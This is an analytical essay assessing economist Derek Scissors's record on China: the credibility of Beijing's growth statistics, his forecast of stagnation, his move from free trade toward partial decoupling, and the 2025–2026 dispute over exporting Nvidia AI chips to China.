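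In *China's Economic Data Are (Still) Not Credible*, Scissors (2012) judged that Beijing was very likely exaggerating growth for 2011 but noted that it understates growth in some years. A year later, in *Chinese Growth, GDP, and Other Things the U.S. Should Doubt*, Scissors (2013) wrote that the statistics bureau could honestly report an improvement because the economy was recovering. He was harsher about the 2.3 percent growth China reported for 2020. In *China's economy probably shrank in 2020*, Scissors (2021) accused the party of lying about the contraction early in the pandemic.

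| Period | Official real growth | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.0% | Scissors: wrong |
| 2009 | 8.7%, later 9.1% | Scissors: China revises growth only upward |
| 2011 | 9.2% | Scissors: very likely exaggerated |
| 2020 | 2.3% | Scissors: output probably fell |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.8% | Bank of Finland institute: about 4.7% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 4.6% | Scissors: unlikely to be accurate |

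Scissors's entries in the table judge the official growth figures without offering an alternative rate, which makes them hard to test. If the official numbers are nonsense, he can't use them to support his own forecast by showing that China is slowing down. He can still use their trend if the exaggeration has been roughly constant, but then he has to give up the idea that it varies unpredictably from year to year.

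The latest dispute began on October 19, 2026, when the statistics bureau reported growth of 4.5 percent for the third quarter and 4.6 percent for the first nine months. Scissors (2026) responded the same day in *Ways China’s Latest GDP Claim Is . . . Odd*. He wrote that there was too little information to check the third-quarter figure by itself but nearly enough to check the nine-month figure, which he called "unlikely to be accurate".

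The bureau's figures are consistent with one another, though invented figures could be made consistent too. In its release, which the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026) carried, farming and related industries grew by 3.7 percent, industry and construction by 3.8 percent and services by 5.2 percent. Weighted by size, these give overall growth of 4.6 percent.

The spending data present a more serious puzzle. Pettis (2025) pointed out in *What does GDP growth (and investment growth) mean in China?* that investment fell by 1.7 percent in the first ten months of 2025, although it makes up well over 40 percent of China's GDP. At a 40 percent share, that fall subtracts about 0.7 percentage points from growth, so everything else would have to grow by more than 9 percent for the economy to reach its growth target of about 5 percent. Nothing suggests that consumer spending was growing that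 fast. Growth in retail sales dropped from 6.4 percent in May to 1.3 percent in November, according to Rhodium Group's *China’s Economy*.

Yet the official GDP accounts for the third quarter of 2025 show investment adding 0.9 percentage points to growth. The monthly investment series and the GDP accounts measure somewhat different things, and falling prices explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that both are right. The GDP accounts are not necessarily the ones at fault, since Rhodium Group thought the monthly series was falling so fast that its reliability was in question.

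The best evidence against a large exaggeration comes from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which averages several alternative estimates of Chinese growth (BOFIT 2025). Its average for the third quarter of 2025 was only 0.1 percentage points below the official 4.8 percent. This covers only one quarter, and such estimates often rely partly on other official data. Earlier research had found a larger exaggeration. Miller cites several studies, including a 2019 Brookings paper by Wei Chen and colleagues, and a Financial Times report from the same month on a study that found China's economy was 12 percent smaller than official data showed. If a gap of that size built up over a decade, official figures overstated growth by a little over one percentage point a year.

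*Measurement Muddle*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that there is still no consensus on China's true growth rate. So Scissors is right that the official figures deserve suspicion, but he has not shown that they are wrong by so much that the economy is stagnating rather than growing moderately.

### Has the forecast come true?

Whether Scissors's forecast of stagnation was right depends on what stagnation means, and his choice of that word has made the forecast harder to judge. The direction was right. Official growth fell from 9.0 percent in 2008 to 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and *The ABCs of PRC GDP* (Chandler 2018) gives a figure of about 6.9 percent for 2017. Scissors was not badly wrong, unlike anyone who in 2009 expected China to keep growing at 9 or 10 percent.

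But an economy growing at 4.6 percent doubles in about 15 years, which is not stagnation in the ordinary sense. The slowdown also does not show that Scissors was right about its cause. Countries usually slow down as they get richer and run out of easy improvements, so China would probably have slowed even if market reform had continued. The rise in debt is better evidence for him, because it suggests that China needed more and more borrowing to sustain even the lower growth rate.

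He might be right about stagnation in a weaker sense. Suppose true growth is only half the official rate, or 2.3 percent. The American economy grew by 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, so China would have more or less stopped catching up, with an income per person about one-sixth of America's at market exchange rates. That would be a major failure for a country with so much room to grow. But growth that low would require a much larger error in the official data than BOFIT finds.

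Scissors's opponents can point to how well the Chinese economy has held up. Pringle reports that, despite heavy American tariffs, third-quarter growth in 2026 beat forecasts, and that in September industrial production rose by 5.5 percent and exports by 36.3 percent. The government was also cutting its spending. Goldman Sachs estimates that a broad measure of the budget deficit narrowed from 11 percent of GDP in December 2025 to 9.4 percent in September 2026. If growth depended entirely on ever more stimulus, it should have fallen further than it did.

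The domestic economy is doing much worse. Investment in property development fell by 20.6 percent over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *China's Economy Grows 4.5% in Third Quarter as Property Investment Falls* (2026), and the statistics bureau cited weak domestic demand. Mao Shengyong, the bureau's deputy commissioner, instead stressed that output had risen by 5.7 trillion yuan, the largest such gain in five years, according to China Economic Net's *China’s Q3 Numbers Say Growth Has Changed Its Address* (2026). That is a rise of about 5.6 percent before adjusting for inflation, so roughly one percentage point of it comes from higher prices.

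Baker offers a better reply to the pessimists. He notes that the media have been predicting China's collapse for three decades, and he argues that its present trouble is insufficient demand, meaning the economy could produce more if people bought more. A government can treat weak demand fairly quickly, by giving households money or spending more itself, but it cannot quickly fix a shortage of young workers. So if Baker is right, some of today's weakness is not the beginning of the decline Scissors expects. Scissors, who described the same imbalance in 2011, could answer that China's leaders have known about weak consumption for many years and have not fixed it.

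*'China Shock' claim misses the point* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes experts and executives who say that critics ignore the resilience of "the world's most complete manufacturing system". Scissors concedes much of this. He told Sellgren that China is better than other countries at producing most of what Americans buy from it, and very good at turning new technology into commercial products. But he argues that this success usually comes at the expense of the firms that invented the technology, because China subsidizes its producers and does not respect intellectual property.

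That complaint about fairness does little to show that the success will end. Subsidized factories can still raise output per worker, which is what an aging country needs most. Scissors's forecast of stagnation holds only if the gains in manufacturing are too small, or require too much debt, to make up for the waste elsewhere and the loss of workers. That may well be the case, but he did not quantify the gains or the losses in the interview. He said that China is a rising threat now and will decline later, perhaps from 2040. The two claims are compatible, but the later he puts the decline, the less the slowdown since 2008 can confirm it.

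## From open trade to partial decoupling and chip controls

Scissors's advice to the US government has changed more than his opinion of the Chinese economy. In 2011 he wanted Washington to leave trade and investment with China mostly alone. By 2022 he wanted it to move some supply chains out of China and stop Americans from financing sensitive Chinese technology. In November 2026 he was pressing Congress over exports of AI chips. His doubts about tariffs changed much less.

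### Against intervention, 2011 to 2018

The titles of Scissors's 2011 Heritage Foundation papers show his support for open trade. "Chinese Outward Investment: More Opportunity Than Danger" came out in July and "Rare Earth Market Fine Without Government Interference" in November. China dominated the supply of rare earths, but free-market advocates usually argue that when a dominant supplier holds back, prices rise and other countries open mines. An October paper dealt with China's currency and subsidies. In his 2010 Senate testimony on the same subject, he had said that a stronger yuan would achieve little.

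*Chinese investments in the United States*, an unsigned 2014 AEI page that draws on Scissors's tracker, made a similar case for Chinese buyers. It put large Chinese investments in the country at just over $70 billion since 2005 and described them as voluntary transactions that benefited Americans with something to sell, including family homes, and supported a small number of jobs. The page probably reflects Scissors's views, but it can't be AEI's official position because the institute doesn't take any, according to a notice in Chris Miller's 2025 testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

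The 2014 page already set limits. It said that "China is not an enemy, but it is not a friend," that Chinese buyers should not get advanced technology with possible military uses, and that officials should watch whether Chinese companies obeyed American law, since few had much experience of competition under the rule of law. The later case for controls greatly widened the exception for technology.

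As the 2016 election approached, Scissors worried about American protectionism. In July he warned readers of China-US Focus that trade barriers could hurt ordinary Americans and bring them little benefit, though he thought some policies more justified than others. In January 2017 he predicted that Beijing would respond forcefully to anything like a 35 percent tariff aimed only at China. A year later he wrote that President Trump would take unprecedented steps to shrink the trade deficit, but that the deficit might not change.

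In a 2022 interview with The Wire China, Scissors pointed out that Trump had put 25 percent tariffs on most Chinese imports, yet the deficit with China was larger than when Trump took office. Scissors thought Trump had been wrong to care so much about the deficit with one country, but had failed even by that standard. The larger deficit is weaker evidence against tariffs than it seems, because Americans bought unusually large amounts of goods during the pandemic, and the deficit might have been even larger without the tariffs.

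### Partial decoupling

Scissors thought the argument over tariffs had distracted Washington from a bigger problem, American investment in Chinese securities. He complained that the United States was fighting an economic cold war with China while "giving them a ton of money". During Trump's term, American holdings of Chinese stocks and bonds rose from $368 billion to $1.15 trillion, or by nearly $200 billion a year.

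That is somewhat overstated. The value of holdings also rises when share prices do, and an American who buys existing shares from another investor gives the Chinese company no money. But companies do receive money when they issue new shares, and strong foreign demand makes it cheaper to raise.

His alternative was partial decoupling, or cutting selected economic ties and keeping others. He would start by completely excluding China from "three or four" supply chains, such as those for medical supplies and the active ingredients in drugs. Low-end semiconductors did not seem critical to him. He left open whether production would move to the United States, treaty allies or countries with free trade agreements.

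Scissors said supply chains were not his personal priority, and he spoke more about money and technology. He thought the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases on security grounds, was working. Chinese investment in the United States, excluding bonds, had fallen to one or two billion dollars a year, though partly because Beijing had restricted outflows. He asked why the US government would stop Chinese companies from buying American technology but let Americans invest heavily in technology developed in China.

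A Chinese company that buys an American laboratory gets existing technology, while an American who invests in a Chinese laboratory helps pay for new technology and owns part of the result. But Scissors thinks this ownership would be worth little in a crisis. He said that if a private Chinese firm had a breakthrough in a sensitive field, it would belong to the state.

In 2009 he had put great weight on whether a company was state-owned or private, but now he judged it by what it did. He would let Americans invest in a state-owned maker of solar-powered buses, but not in a private firm at the frontier of biotechnology.

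He was willing to let Americans put another $150 billion a year into Chinese consumer products and invest in care for the elderly, which he expected to be the world's biggest market of its kind. That $150 billion is more than three-quarters of the yearly increase he had just complained about, so partial decoupling would change what Americans finance in China much more than how much they invest there. American investment in soft drinks could still free Chinese savings for chips, but those savings can't replace the contacts and expertise that investors in new technology often bring as easily as they can replace American money.

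He also wanted stronger export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods to certain buyers or require a license for it. Congress had told the Commerce Department to tighten them when it reformed CFIUS. Three and a half years later, Scissors counted several dozen actions on emerging technologies and none on "foundational" ones, established technologies that China still wanted to acquire and improve. Commerce was waiting for allies to act too, so that American companies would not lose business to foreign rivals. Scissors replied that the allies would never act until the United States did. He accused the department of putting exporters' sales ahead of the national interest.

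Commerce's worry was reasonable. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, reports a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of companies waiting for export licenses said a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. These companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want their licenses, but a control achieves little if the buyer can easily go elsewhere.

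But on advanced chips, later events favored Scissors's view. In October 2022, seven months after the interview, the United States banned exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and allied governments have also restricted exports of the machines that make such chips. According to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, these restrictions have left China's best chip factories far behind those that supply Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

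Scissors admitted that decoupling "will be costly" but gave no estimate, which makes it hard to judge whether three supply chains are too few or too many. He said that companies objecting to the loss of critical Chinese suppliers "need to shut up". But he opposed starting a complete break, which he thought would be very painful. A break might still come if Xi attacked Taiwan, which Scissors considered more likely around 2027 and mainly if Xi felt politically threatened.

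Scissors did not present this as a change of mind, but much of his reasoning was about Xi, who he thought put control ahead of growth. He also argued that Xi had broken Deng Xiaoping's promise on Hong Kong, which made assurances about Taiwan less credible. His other reason was that the pandemic had exposed a dependence on Chinese suppliers that American companies had not corrected on their own. This last point is the hardest to reconcile with his confidence in 2011 that the market would take care of rare earth supply.

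### The Nvidia case

In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the chip controls by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to McGuire's figures, the H200 has nine times the processing power the export rules otherwise allow.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company and Nvidia customer, brought attention back to the controls in November 2026. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024 for possible export violations, that Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and that Justice was now leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed replied that it had cooperated with inspectors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), and Singapore's police had found no offense. However, The Straits Times' *US releases details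 of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigations continue.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls without smuggling. They could not buy the best American chips, but they could legally rent time on them in foreign data centers, many in Southeast Asia. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of November 16 meant to close this "remote access loophole".

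On November 9, days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Scissors wrote that Republicans had to pass serious legislation on China before the new Congress took over, or their two years in control of the government would end in near-total failure. In a November 16 post on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, he wrote that Huang and others were misreading Xi and willfully ignoring China's successes so far in becoming less dependent on the rest of the world.

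A week later, Scissors and Wong wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. The rental rule was out by then, but an administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than it can undo a law, and Scissors had distrusted the Commerce Department since at least 2022.

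David Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that members of Congress had introduced a "historic package of bills" on export controls. Another proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, set off a struggle over whether Congress or the president controls export policy, according to Lawfare.

These positions do not make Scissors or AEI's other China specialists opponents of technology exports in general. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, his colleague Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) wants the United States to export advanced computing power, "just not to China".

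### Huang's case for selling

Huang earns money from the sales he defends, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He made it at length in *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Huang's main example is 5G, the mobile phone technology. When foreign restrictions seemed to have confined the Chinese company Huawei to its home market, it grew large by serving a billion phone users there, then sold its equipment across the Belt and Road countries. Huang expects the same with AI chips, where Huawei is China's leading designer. He argues that if Nvidia stays out of the world's second-largest technology market, Huawei will have it to itself.

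Software makes the danger greater. Each AI program written for CUDA, Nvidia's computing system, makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next customer. Huang says half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He wants them to build on an American system, because otherwise they will build a complete Chinese one and export it. He also says that controls have not set China back, since its chip industry has doubled every year while the industry elsewhere has grown by 20 to 30 percent.

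Huang could accept everything Scissors says about Xi and still make this argument. Xi may want Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, but the companies want whatever works best. Every order Nvidia wins deprives Huawei of money and practical experience. Huang also doesn't want unlimited sales. Nvidia's written statement for his questioning in Congress accepted that the government should not permit every sale, according to Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026).

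People outside the chip industry have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller notes that Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's products. He argues that Washington is helping Beijing by pushing those companies toward local suppliers.

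But Mueller's evidence also supports Scissors. If Beijing turns away chips that Washington is willing to sell, Nvidia can't count on making anyone there dependent on them. Lawfare notes that China has both approved and restricted imports of the disputed chips. That is roughly how a government would act if it wanted American chips to fill a gap without displacing its own. McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. If so, Beijing wants American chips more than Scissors's argument might suggest, but it still controls how many its companies buy.

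An article in Just Security gives another reason to doubt that dependence would last. Unlike electricity, which a power company can cut off, a chip keeps working after a single purchase. Chinese developers can use CUDA today and put their own software on the same chips later. American AI labs have already reduced their reliance on Nvidia's system without any political pressure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published an excerpt that describes the chips as "less of an addiction than a gateway drug".

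### How many chips can China make?

Scissors's November 16 post is titled "You Can't Addict Someone Who Has Their Own Lab", but another AEI page lists it with "Wants" instead of "Has". McGuire's figures fit "Wants" much better. The best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best when McGuire wrote, and he expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its current one, according to the company's own published plans.

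Huawei hopes to make up for its chips' lower quality by producing more of them. McGuire tests this by assuming that the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he used, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia would also make more and better chips.

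Even at Huang's growth rates, China would need six or seven years to close this gap. That assumes Chinese output starts at 5 percent of Nvidia's and doubles every year, while Nvidia's grows by 20 to 30 percent a year. Nvidia's computing output has been growing much faster than the 20 to 30 percent assumed here.

McGuire's analysis also weakens the common defense that chip sales to China are too small to worry about, because a shipment that is small for the seller can be enormous for the buyer. By McGuire's estimate, three million H200s would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's computing output for 2026, but more computing power than China could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang uses this defense while also treating the sales as vital to American leadership.

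China has made progress, as Scissors says. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cites research finding that China's makers of chip equipment have matured much faster than seemed plausible a few years ago, and that Huawei is building factories to produce 7-nanometer chips on a commercial scale. Nvidia last used that generation of manufacturing for a chip released in 2020, so these factories could make China more self-sufficient without making its chips as advanced as America's.

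Scissors and McGuire both want controls, but their reasons are in some tension. McGuire thinks controls work because China can't replace American chips, while Scissors thinks selling the chips is pointless because China is determined to replace them. Both can be right if the replacement takes many years. But the Chinese successes that support Scissors's argument also reduce the time the controls will gain.

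Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares strict chip controls with a more transactional policy, under which Chinese companies could rent American chips through big American cloud providers. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
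|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Xi will pursue self-reliance at the same speed whatever Washington does, strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in either column. That is close to Scissors's view. If Huang is right, however, strict controls would make Chinese chip production grow quickly, while selling chips to China would keep that growth slow. The American lead in 2027 would then be twelve times under controls and seven times under sales, but by 2030 it would be five times under both policies, and controls would have left China with a much stronger chip industry. Scissors's case is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the longer run.

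All of this assumes that the government can enforce its rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Rhodium Group concludes that Washington has to stop smuggling and unregulated rental under either policy, since even a government that wants to sell China some computing power needs to control how much. Scissors and Wong's case for closing loopholes is therefore strong even if Huang is right about sales.

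Controls may not be enough. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* warns that further restrictions would hurt American companies without improving security. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also for CSIS, is more moderate. He accepts that controls can delay China but not that they can secure lasting American leadership, and he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Scissors may agree about research, but in 2022 he scorned President Biden's domestic spending, saying that borrowing money for programs at home "is not competing with China". If controls mainly delay China, his policy also needs a plan for what the United States should do in the meantime.
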